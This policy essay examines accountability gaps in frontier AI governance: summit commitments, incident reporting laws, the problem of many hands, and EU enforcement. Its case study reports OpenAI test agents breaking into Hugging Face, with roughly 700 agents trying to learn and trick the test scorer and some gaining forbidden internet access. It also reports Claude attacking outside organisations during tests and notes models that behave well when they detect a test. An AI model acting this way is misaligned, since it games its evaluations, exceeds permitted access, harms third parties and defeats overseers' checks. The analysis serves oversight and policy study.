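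Company scientists fail most of the other tests of independence. Their employer pays them, often partly in shares that would lose value if a major release failed. Managers appoint them and can decide which findings to publish. Their research may still be correct, and many of them joined their companies because they were worried about AI. But outsiders see only the results the company releases and cannot tell what it has kept back.

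Two resignations in autumn 2026 brought this conflict into public view. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, left in September. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent, but judged current models to be low-risk. Hubinger's estimate supports Coxon's warning about extinction more than it answers Coxon's criticism of Anthropic.

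David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company by early October and called its culture "broken". Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026) gives the company's reply that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary. Robinson's criticism deserves particular attention because outsiders learn about OpenAI's tests largely from the reports he oversaw. But his criticism is as general as OpenAI's reply, and it does not identify an error in any of those reports.

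In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026), Bengio urged people who care most about safety to leave the leading developers. He was giving his own opinion, which the rules of the two scientific bodies do not prevent, but doing so may make his neutrality as a chair harder to defend to governments that favour the industry. Bengio and colleagues state that their report does not necessarily represent the chair's views, and its many writers and reviewers offer some protection against one person's opinions. Bengio also founded LawZero, a non-profit that researches safer forms of AI and could employ some of those who leave.

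Safety researchers at AI companies have a good argument for leaving. A respected safety team reassures customers, officials and new recruits, even when managers can overrule it or, as at OpenAI, decide without it. Safety research can also make a model easier to sell, and so speed up the race the researchers fear. Someone who has left can usually criticise the company more freely, as Geoffrey Hinton did after he left Google.

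If their most careful staff resigned, AI companies would keep building models and hire replacements, who might be less willing to delay a launch. A company needs capable staff who worry about the risks to make good decisions about matters like Anthropic's restriction of its Mythos model. Outsiders need such staff too, because as long as government experts mainly receive the data that developers choose to share, the quality of that data depends on the people who run the tests. Scientists who resign still know about past models but lose access to new ones.

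Hubinger's public estimate also shows that an employee can speak bluntly about the dangers of AI in general without leaving the company, at least at Anthropic. Criticising a particular product that the employer is about to sell is harder.

The case for staying is therefore strongest for people who can delay a release or whose results the company publishes in full. It is much weaker for people whose warnings managers can ignore, because they lend the company credibility but gain little influence. Bengio's advice suits this second group better, and it would do the most good if those who left went to universities and public institutes, which are short of people with their experience.

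Legal protection also affects how independent scientists are. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It ended the practice after the news site Vox exposed it. California's SB 53 now forbids large developers from punishing staff responsible for assessing critical safety risks for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act to the authorities. Scientists who report less serious concerns about a model must rely on other laws for protection.

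## Where no one can be held to account

Scientists who report a danger can achieve little unless someone has the power to make the company explain itself. Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, includes this power in his definition of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He wanted to know whether the EU's institutions lacked accountability, as critics said, but found that people used the word for almost anything good about a government. He narrowed it to a relationship between an actor and a *forum*. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

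A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a single journalist. The duty to explain and the consequences may each be legal or informal, and the consequences can include bad publicity that ends a career. Bovens requires only that consequences are possible, because this separates being held to account from merely giving out information. The consequences can also come from someone other than the forum. An audit office, for example, can usually expose waste but must rely on parliament to put pressure on the minister.

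Suppose a restaurant's fridge fails. The owner is responsible for the food even if no one checks it. If she posts the fridge's temperatures on the door, she is transparent. She is accountable only if someone, such as a food inspector, can ask her why the fridge was warm, judge her answer and close the kitchen.

International summits can easily blur this distinction because, according to Bovens, French, German, Spanish, Japanese and other languages have no exact equivalent of "accountability". He also separates accountability, which comes after a decision, from consultation, which comes before it. Civil society groups could help draft every summit text and still have no way to make a government explain why it broke a promise.

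### Five kinds of gap

An *accountability gap* exists when a party has a responsibility but at least one element of accountability is missing. Bovens lists seven elements, and five practical requirements follow from them. Somebody in particular must owe the explanation, and a forum must exist to hear it. The forum needs information about what the actor did and a standard to judge it by, which Bovens does not list separately but which any judgement presupposes. The actor must also have something to lose. The summits provide an example of each gap:

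- *No named duty-holder.* At Seoul, ministers encouraged "all relevant actors" to remedy the harm that AI causes, without naming any of them.
- *No standard.* The same ministers never produced the common thresholds for severe risk that they had planned, which left only each company's own limits.
- *No information.* The Seoul companies promised to report publicly on how they carry out their safety frameworks. In September 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project said that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including on loss of control, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*.
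- *No forum.* When the Paris summit opened without the promised thresholds, no body had the job of asking 27 governments and the EU why.
- *No consequence.* Mistral missed the Paris deadline for publishing a framework and was still welcome at the next summit.

Some gaps are much easier to close than others. A company can supply missing information by publishing a document, but penalties usually require a law. Closing one gap may achieve little on its own. More publicity about Mistral's missing framework, for example, would not have given anyone the power to fine the company.

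### Who answers to whom

The table applies the five requirements to the main relationships in AI safety. It treats California as the home government because several leading developers are based there.

| Who answers to whom | Named duty-holder | Standard | Information | Forum | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company to its home government | Yes | Partly: the company writes most of it | Partly: the law covers only some incidents | Yes: the attorney general and the courts | Yes: fines and court orders |
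| Company to the public | Yes | Partly: the company's own promises | Partly: mostly what the company publishes | Partly: the press, and courts for those who can sue | Partly: bad publicity or damages |
| Company to other affected states | Partly | No, unless the state has its own law | Partly: what others choose to share | No, unless the state has its own regulator | No, unless the state can enforce its own law |
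| Government to the next summit | Yes, if it signed | Partly: most duties are vague | No duty to report | No | No |
| Government to its own parliament | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes, in a democracy | Yes, in a democracy |
| UN scientific panel to the General Assembly | Yes | Yes: its mandate | Yes: its public reports | Yes: regular meetings with its co-chairs | Yes: the Assembly can change its terms |

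The UN panel is the only party with all five elements, although it has less power to cause harm than any company or government in the table. Making the panel more accountable would not necessarily improve it, because its independence depends on governments having no control over its text.

Parliaments can question and remove ministers only over matters they hear about. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) points out that nobody has to tell Parliament when a developer refuses to give Britain's AI Security Institute early access to a model. Members may therefore never learn that the government's main safeguard has failed.

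AI companies have their weakest relationship with the foreign states their models affect. The San Francisco news site Mission Local cites a Reuters report of a previously undisclosed incident in May 2026, in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. Germany can at least turn to the EU, which enforces its AI Act against foreign developers. A country without such a law would have to ask the company for an explanation, or ask the American government to obtain one.

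### No follow-up between summits

Governments are even less accountable to one another than companies are to governments. Hickok and colleagues point out that the summits have no secretariat and no way to track progress on promises from one meeting to the next. Each new host therefore starts without a list of unfinished work. The leaders' session at Seoul was a small exception, since a few participants were due to report there on their Bletchley commitments.

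The people who made a promise may also have left office before anyone can ask them about it. Britain and the United States had both changed governments by the Paris summit. A state's commitments outlast its ministers, but a new minister can easily disclaim responsibility for a predecessor's non-binding promise.

Hosts have little reason to ask about the last declaration. They want as many leaders as possible to come, and a leader who expects awkward questions may send a deputy instead. Hickok and colleagues warn that without monitoring, the commitments could become "performative".

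A review could be useful without penalties. At the UN Human Rights Council in Geneva, every member state takes questions from other governments about its human rights record every few years, and has to say which of their recommendations it accepts. Many states then do little, but by Bovens's definition public embarrassment can count as a consequence. The Swiss hosts could ask each government for two pages on what it did about its earlier AI promises, publish the answers and list the governments that sent nothing, though a few guests might stay away as a result.

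### A rating of "failing"

Rost assesses accountability under the companies' voluntary commitments most directly. He used the same six questions from political theory to evaluate six arrangements for governing AI or similar risks, and rated each arrangement strong, adequate, strained or failing on each question. On accountability, he asked whether Bovens's conditions work in practice, with an independent forum and demonstrated enforcement.

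The voluntary commitments, including those from Seoul, were the only arrangement Rost rated as failing on accountability. He argues that companies choose what to disclose, and that no outside body can make them justify a safety decision or penalise them for a bad one. When Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in May 2025, some observers thought it had weakened several commitments, but nobody outside the company could demand a justification. Rost rated American regulation of AI medical devices as strong, because the regulator reviews evidence before a device goes on sale and can order a recall afterwards. He rated the EU's AI Act as strained, partly because it relies heavily on companies to assess themselves.

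Rost's test is stricter than Bovens's own, which requires only that consequences be possible and accepts informal ones. Rost also goes too far when he writes that none of Bovens's conditions function, since companies do publish frameworks, and outside groups score them and criticise them in public. But companies can ignore these critics because they have no obligation to answer, so his overall verdict is still about right for the promises on their own.

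The comparison with Britain is less convincing. Rost rated the AI Security Institute's accountability as adequate, citing its published evaluations and scrutiny by a parliamentary committee. This evidence shows how accountable the institute is to the public, whereas his evidence on the voluntary commitments concerns how accountable companies are to anyone. The better British rating therefore does not mean that AI companies are more accountable in Britain. Rost also rated the British arrangement as failing on the power to correct a dangerous model, because the institute cannot make a developer change anything.

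He acknowledges that another analyst could reach different ratings, and he wants others to repeat the exercise. The law has also begun to turn the promises into obligations. The sponsor of SB 53, California's AI safety law, says in a press release on the State Senate's website that the law "codifies these voluntary commitments". The state can now enforce a company's framework, even if its wording has not changed.

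### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not told the agents to attack another company. The incident gave governments a chance to see how well their arrangements worked when a leading developer lost control of its models.

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without help, days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own tests, according to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED. Hugging Face was also the first to report the attack publicly, on 16 July. Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a worried customer to ask whether its own data was safe. OpenAI then traced the attack to its own agents and admitted this publicly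 on 21 July.

It may have had no legal duty to do so. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examine the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which all define a reportable "critical safety incident" in the same way. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as bodily injury. For the fourth, all of the following must be true:

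- The model deceived its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.
- This happened outside a test designed to produce that behaviour.
- The incident showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena thought the last condition would be the hardest to meet, because the attack had injured nobody and cost relatively little. California officials reached a similar conclusion. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the governor's emergency services office said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local.

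These laws require a report only if a model has deceived its developer, but officials often need a detailed report to find out whether it has. Even a mandatory report needs little more than the date and a short summary. OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing its role, although Hugging Face was already investigating and might have traced the attack on its own.

#### Who investigated, and on what terms

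OpenAI led the main investigation into its own conduct. OpenAI (2026) said that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, would help and that its own Safety and Security Committee would oversee the review. It also invited METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI risks, to examine what the agents had done. OpenAI and the two research groups published reports on 26 August.

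*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms that Greenblatt and his fellow investigators accepted. They could study the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, but not the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the breach, or the quality of the company's own investigation and repairs. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including the agents' written reasoning. Almost all their data came from 7 to 13 July, a period OpenAI had chosen. The investigators took no payment from the company.

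Three researchers spent six days in total on OpenAI's premises, according to the report's opening, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They found that roughly 700 agents had joined the attack, mostly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

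This was useful research, and few companies have let outsiders read so much of their models' reasoning after a failure. But the investigators were explaining the agents' conduct rather than the company's, on which accountability depends. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that an internal team had noticed agents gaining forbidden internet access in late May, and that some early signals should have led to a faster response. The agreement did not cover who knew about those signals or why testing continued, which were among the most important questions for a forum to ask.

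American air-crash investigators choose their own questions and can demand an airline's records. METR wants AI incidents to be handled more like this. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR proposes that companies log incidents systematically and that, ideally, independent researchers investigate the most serious ones. But unless a law gives the researchers a right to the evidence, each company could still set the terms of an investigation.

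#### Which standard applied

OpenAI planned to review the incident with two internal bodies under its Preparedness Framework, a safety framework it had written itself. The only visible link between this response and a summit promise is that the companies that signed the Seoul commitments had agreed to publish and follow such frameworks. But there is no sign that a summit commitment changed what anyone did. OpenAI's framework was older than the Seoul commitments, and the company did not mention a summit in its first account of the incident.

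The Bletchley plan fitted the incident badly because it treated tests as a safeguard before a model's release. In this case the harm came from a test, and the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The Seoul ministers' thresholds would have been more relevant, since evading human oversight was one of the two severe risks the ministers had named. If governments had finished setting those thresholds, officials could have compared the incident with an agreed limit.

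#### What followed

OpenAI made the first changes itself. It paused part of the training of its latest models, kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold, and began monitoring agents more closely in training and tests. For the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. These measures are substantial, but OpenAI chose them and can decide when to relax them.

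OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Its leaders had opposed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident. Wiener was running for Congress at the time and had an interest in being proved right, but the audits would at least have given outsiders a regular reason to examine the company's safeguards.

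State attorneys general soon began to act as a forum. In August, a coalition of them wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company "may have violated State and federal law", including laws on consumer protection and data privacy (City & State PA, 2026). The Alabama Attorney General (2026) went further and issued a subpoena. Members of Congress also asked OpenAI for records but obtained little, according to Mission Local. California opened an investigation in September and served its own subpoena on the 30th. *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball) mentions reports that the Federal Trade Commission was also likely to step up an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers.

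On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that he called the attack "entirely foreseeable". The suit relies on general state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, meaning interference with rights that a community shares. Bonta wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged violations.

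Bonta alleges in the complaint that OpenAI told the state's investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during tests, but had disclosed only 27 to the public (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). If both numbers are correct, the public knew about no more than a third of the incidents until a government with legal powers asked about them.

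OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The company pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. A court has yet to decide whether OpenAI broke the law.

The fines may be small. California is asking for $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the total would be $400,000. Counting violations another way, such as by the number of people OpenAI misled, would produce a much larger sum. An order to change how the company tests its models would probably matter more than a fine of either size.

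Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety were deceptive. This could give voluntary commitments some legal force, because a company may break the law if it falsely tells customers that it is keeping them. The Seoul commitments could be used in the same way, at least in places with similar consumer laws.

### Whether existing institutions are enough

Some people think that AI companies already answer to enough forums. Courts can make them pay for harm, customers and investors can leave, journalists can expose them, and insurers can charge more for dangerous behaviour. None of these depends on a summit, and general laws can cover a new kind of accident before legislators know about it. The Hugging Face case partly supports this view, since California had no AI law that required a report but still found grounds to sue.

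**Courts.** California brought its case about two months after opening its investigation, which is quick for a complicated dispute, and obtained information that OpenAI had not made public. But the case depended on an attorney general with the staff and the will to pursue one of his state's most important companies. Private victims may be less willing to sue a developer whose help they want. After the attack, OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to its models for cyber-defence, and Hugging Face's chief executive publicly thanked it for the collaboration. Courts also usually act after the damage is done, which is acceptable for a few stolen datasets but not for the disasters that worried the governments at Bletchley.

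**Markets.** OpenAI said that the incident did not affect its customers' data or the availability of its products, so customers had little reason of their own to leave. Investors may have more influence in future. Fortune (2026) reported in June that OpenAI was preparing to go public while several states were investigating the safety of its chatbot's users. A listed company has to warn shareholders about serious risks to its business. But shareholders care about harm to outsiders mainly when the company might have to pay for it, so their influence depends partly on the courts.

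**The press.** Journalists found things that OpenAI had left out. Forlini noticed that the company's technical report omitted the instructions its researchers had given the agents, and asked about them, but OpenAI did not respond. Reuters uncovered the incident with the German website. Bovens accepts a journalist as a forum, and the publicity clearly added to the pressure on OpenAI, but a reporter cannot make a company answer questions or hand over records.

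An insurer could require better safeguards before covering a developer, much as fire insurers ask for sprinklers. In its first account, OpenAI lists security advisers, researchers and its own committee among those taking part in the response, but no insurer. Accidents like this one are also hard to price because an insurer needs to know how often they happen. Counting only the incidents OpenAI made public would have led it to badly underestimate the risk. An insurer also has little to charge for if victims rarely make claims.

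All four would work better if companies had to report more. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a system that trusts companies to manage their risks and lets public bodies check what they say, but argues that California still needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Arnold and Llerena would extend reporting to unexpected dangerous behaviour and to models that companies use only internally, and would give officials the power to investigate. They also point out that when disclosure is voluntary, the companies that disclose the most attract the most scrutiny. OpenAI could reasonably complain that this has happened to it. A reporting duty that covered every large developer would remove the advantage of staying silent.

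## Whether sharing responsibility weakens it

Better reporting would achieve little if each party could blame the others once the facts came out. A developer could say that a government institute had tested its model, the institute could say that it had no power to stop the release, and a bank using the model could say that it had trusted them both. Even so, many people think sharing responsibility is unavoidable. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Maria Basso of the World Economic Forum thinks AI regulation can hardly have one clear line of responsibility. She says the firms that build AI, the organisations that deploy it and governments must share the task.

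Critics reply that a responsibility everyone shares is one that nobody feels. Their *dilution argument* runs as follows:

1. Many parties contribute to an outcome, such as the release of a dangerous model.
2. No party's part in it is decisive or visible.
3. People hold a party to account only for a decisive, visible part.
4. Therefore, no one answers for the outcome.

### The problem of many hands

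The argument goes back to the American political theorist Dennis Thompson, who was writing about governments. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, observed that so many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible for it. He called this the *problem of many hands*. One common response puts the responsibility on whoever is in charge, and another spreads it over the whole organisation. Thompson thought both distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each official helped to cause the result, and whether she acted knowingly and freely.

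Ibo van de Poel and his co-authors later defined the problem more strictly. According to their definition, quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, it occurs when a collective "can reasonably be held morally responsible for an outcome" but none of its individual members can. In Thompson's version, someone may well be responsible, but it is hard to work out who. Under the stricter definition, even a perfect investigation would find nobody responsible, because each person had a good excuse. A summit host could therefore address Thompson's version by collecting better records, but that would not solve van de Poel's.

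Van de Poel and his co-authors also describe a separate version of the problem for each sense of responsibility. They apply it to loose groups as well as organisations, with climate change as one example.

A summit is also a loose group. Its participants have no common budget for paying compensation, whereas a ministry can pay it even when none of its officials is at fault. But a few dozen governments and companies are much easier to keep track of than thousands of officials.

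### Whose part is decisive

Many parties contribute to most harms from AI, but how many depends on how one describes the harm. *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014) cites the 2010 explosion on a BP oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico, which killed 11 workers and released nearly five million barrels of oil. Nobody could find one person who caused all the environmental damage, but it is easier to find out who neglected the usual precautions in drilling the well. Similarly, one can probably find out who let the tests continue after staff saw agents reach the internet, even though the question "Who lost control of AI?" has no useful answer.

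A developer can withhold a model without anyone's agreement, as Anthropic showed when it restricted Mythos, so the claim that no party's part is decisive is plainly false for the release of a model. Adding more checks need not make any party less decisive. If three bodies can each stop a release and all three miss a fault, each one's mistake was decisive, because any of them could have prevented the harm. Giving outside testers a veto would therefore create more decisive parties. At present, most government institutes can only advise.

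The claim is more plausible for harms that build up across many users. If millions of people use several companies' models to write fake reviews, shoppers may stop trusting reviews altogether, though no single user or company caused this alone.

A party can help cause something without being decisive. Suppose five directors vote unanimously to launch a product when three votes would have been enough. Each director can truthfully say that the launch would have gone ahead without her vote. Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, count an act as a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the result. Any three of the votes were sufficient and two were not, so every director helped cause the launch. To be responsible, a director must also have been able to act for herself and have had a reasonable alternative, such as voting no.

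Braham and van Hees go on to prove a result about group decisions. They imagine a committee choosing between two theorists, Ben and Alice, and an econometrician, Charlie. The vote is tied, and the chair breaks the tie by voting for Ben. A member who voted for Alice helped to create the tie, and is partly responsible for the job going to a theorist but not for its going to a man. The reverse is true of a member who voted for Charlie. Braham and van Hees call this *fragmentation*, because people are responsible for different features of one outcome.

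They prove that if no member can dictate the result, a procedure can guarantee that every feature of it has someone responsible for it only if the procedure allows fragmentation. Their model is idealised and concerns individuals' moral responsibility, so it does not prevent a court from holding several companies liable for the same loss. But it counts against the hope that everyone at a summit could be equally responsible for everything, with no part left without someone responsible. Since no participant can dictate the result of a summit, it is safer to specify who is responsible for which part.

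How much officials know about a company's role in an incident depends largely on what the rules require it to report. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post, 高 reports. Officials didn't know about OpenAI's part until the company chose to reveal it, which supports a duty to report but doesn't show that sharing responsibility weakens it.

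### Answering without being decisive

People often hold others responsible for acts that make no difference on their own. *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* gives the example of a powerful new fishing hook. One person who uses it catches more fish and harms nobody, but if many people use it, the fishery collapses. Someone who asks what would happen if everyone felt free to use the hook will conclude that even the first user acts wrongly. The same reasoning applies to a company that relaxes one safeguard because its contribution to the danger is small.

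Under joint liability, each party is liable for the whole loss, but this does not always make the parties more careful. Suppose four companies run a service together and expect to lose 100,000 euros from a fault that a 40,000-euro inspection would prevent. If each expects to bear a quarter of the loss, a company that pays for the whole inspection saves itself only 25,000 euros, so none of them pays. Joint liability does not change this if the company that the victim sues can recover the other three shares from its partners. But if a contract assigns the inspection to one company and makes it bear the full loss for skipping it, that company will spend 40,000 euros to avoid losing 100,000.

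Joint liability can also be unfair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* describes a long dispute over how to hold a group responsible for harm that only a few members directly caused, while being fair to the rest.

The American philosopher Iris Marion Young offered a solution to this problem for duties about the future. She asked who should do something about sweatshops when, as Collins recounts, every company in the supply chain is under pressure and seems to have an excuse. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), Young argued that everyone who takes part in a process that produces injustice shares a duty to help change it, whether or not they deserve blame. How much each participant should do depends on its power over the process, what it gains, its interest in change and its ability to act with others. By this standard, a leading AI developer should do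 a great deal about the spread of fake reviews and a small shop that uses a chatbot much less, though the shop could join others in asking for safer products.

Young's approach suits harms that build up gradually, for which blame is hard to divide. It is weaker when a party does nothing, because Young was reluctant to blame people even then. In her foreword to Young's book, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum objected that someone who keeps ignoring a duty eventually becomes guilty of neglect. Nussbaum seems right, since otherwise a company could accept a share of the responsibility at every summit and never have to answer for ignoring it.

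### What three checks are worth

Critics who accept that somebody is responsible can still argue that sharing responsibility makes people careless. Suppose a developer, a public institute and a business customer each test a model, and each misses 10 per cent of its dangerous faults. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss a particular fault is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent. But if each tester relaxes because the other two exist, and misses half the faults, that chance rises to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 per cent, which is worse than the 10 per cent missed by one careful tester.

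Three checkers do worse than one careful checker only if they become so careless that each misses more than about 46 per cent of faults, over four times as many as before.

The calculation makes four assumptions:

- Every check looks for every fault.
- Any one of the three testers can stop the release.
- A tester working alone would still miss only 10 per cent.
- The misses are independent, so a fault that escapes one test is no more likely to escape the next.

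Independence is the least realistic of these assumptions. The last column of the table shows the effect if every test misses the same 5 per cent of faults because the model behaves well whenever it detects a test.

| Faults each check misses | Missed by all three, if independent | Missed by all three, with a shared 5% blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 20% | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| 30% | 2.7% | 6.7% |
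| 40% | 6.4% | 9.8% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 15.1% |

Among careful testers, the blind spot makes the result about 50 times worse, and a fourth test of the same kind would hardly help. A different kind of check, such as monitoring the model's behaviour after release, might help. The UN's scientific panel found that companies largely design the tests of their own models. Real checks probably share many blind spots as a result, so copying another tester's methods may be a bigger danger than relaxing because the other tester exists.

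### Bystanders and organisations

Psychologists have measured how much less likely people are to act when others could. In 1968, John Darley and Bibb Latané put students in separate rooms in New York to discuss college life over an intercom. One of the speakers, whose voice was a recording, then seemed to have a seizure. Among students who thought only they could hear it, 85 per cent went for help before the seizure ended. The figure fell to 62 per cent among those who thought one other person was listening, and to 31 per cent among those who thought four others were. Darley and Latané called this *diffusion of responsibility*.

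Despite these results, the victim would not have been much worse off in the larger group. If five people each have a 31 per cent chance of going for help, and act independently, the chance that at least one goes is 84 per cent, almost the same as with a single listener.

Later research supports a moderate version of the bystander effect. Fischer and colleagues (2011) combined studies with more than 7,000 participants and found that the presence of others generally made a person less likely to help, though less so in dangerous emergencies. Philpot and colleagues (2020) watched security camera footage of 219 street conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander stepped in in about nine out of ten conflicts, and someone was more likely to help when more people were present.

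All these people had no assigned role and little time to think. An AI developer or a safety institute has months, written records and staff whose job is to test models. These differences should make neglect less likely. But an organisation also saves money when someone else does the work, so it has a motive to leave the work to others that the students did not have.

There is less direct evidence about organisations. *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* applies the problem of many hands to AI and argues that people play down the moral importance of their own acts when several are involved. *Research funders' roles and perceived responsibilities*, a study of Swedish medical research funders, warns that collective responsibility for putting results into practice may become no one's. Both draw these claims from theory and do not measure the effect. Hospitals are a closer comparison because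 many require two nurses to check a high-risk drug. Koyama and colleagues (2020) reviewed the research on this practice and found insufficient evidence that it reduces errors.

Even in a crowd, people can be much more likely to act if they have agreed to take on a specific task. In 1975, the psychologist Thomas Moriarty staged thefts of a radio on a New York beach. When the owner had asked a neighbour to watch his things, 95 per cent of the neighbours tried to stop the thief. When he had only asked for a light, 20 per cent did.

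In his 2014 article, Thompson proposes a similar remedy for organisations. After a failure, an independent investigation would separate individual mistakes from faults in the organisation's structure. The organisation would then name overseers to watch for those faults. If it failed again, everyone would know who should have acted, even if many people had contributed. He admits the irony of "creating more hands", but their responsibilities would be much more precise.

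He contrasts this with the official commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which chose not to blame individuals. One of its chairs later said that naming people would have broken up the commission. In its report, the commission instead blamed a "failure of imagination", and readers could not tell whose job needed to change. Reviewers of an AI accident could easily leave the same gap if they blamed "safety culture" without identifying who could have stopped the test.

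### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI shows that many people can help draft rules without sharing the blame for breaking them. The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead the work, including Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, who had both been prominent at the Bletchley summit. About 1,000 companies, academics, civil society groups and others could comment on the drafts, and the experts completed the text in July 2025. The Commission and the member states approved it, and each company then decided whether to sign.

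The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright and safety. The safety chapter applies only to developers of the most capable models and requires them to assess severe risks and report serious incidents. They must use independent evaluators unless they cannot find qualified ones or their model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

Companies and governments lobbied hard over the text. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor corporate influence, complained that developers had attended special workshops with the drafters while civil society had fewer chances to speak. The US government wrote to the Commission to oppose a draft. Dozens of European companies, including Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act's main duties. One draft let developers choose whether to consider threats to fundamental rights, but the final version requires them at least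 to consider them.

This gives some support to the argument that companies capture the agenda. But the lobbyists could not remove the basic duties, because the AI Act already contained them and the Code only sets out how to fulfil them.

Signatories of the Code include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the law and show in some other way that they do, and Christoph notes that they can expect more requests for information.

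The AI Act therefore places legal duties for each model on the company that provides it and makes the AI Office responsible for enforcing them. The Office can demand documents, examine a model, order the company to reduce a risk and, in extreme cases, have the model withdrawn. The Commission can also make a company's promises to reduce a risk legally binding. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The maximum for Google's parent company, Alphabet, would exceed nine billion euros, while California's AI safety law limits fines to a million dollars per violation.

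By contrast, Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the American accord of September 2026, officially the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", as part of a self-regulatory approach. No public body has comparable powers to enforce it.

#### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. During the year in between, its staff discussed compliance with developers, and the European Commission still calls such talks its "first tool of choice". A regulation on how the Office examines models and conducts cases that may lead to fines followed on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

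The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A week later, the Commission said it had written to more than 30 companies, The Star reported in *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). These requests come before any formal investigation.

The first difficult case concerns OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic had disclosed that its Claude model reached the internet during tests in the summer and attacked three outside organisations. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was looking into this and the Hugging Face break-in. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must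 remain under human direction’*). The European Commission says the Office's independent scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October.

By 6 December, the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic but had not opened any. It said it was still assessing their replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

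Lawyers doubt that the AI Act applies to the two incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the EU has made a party responsible for each model and given an authority the power to punish that party, but neither step helps when the harm comes before a release. Governments could correct this by extending the Act's duties to dangerous tests.

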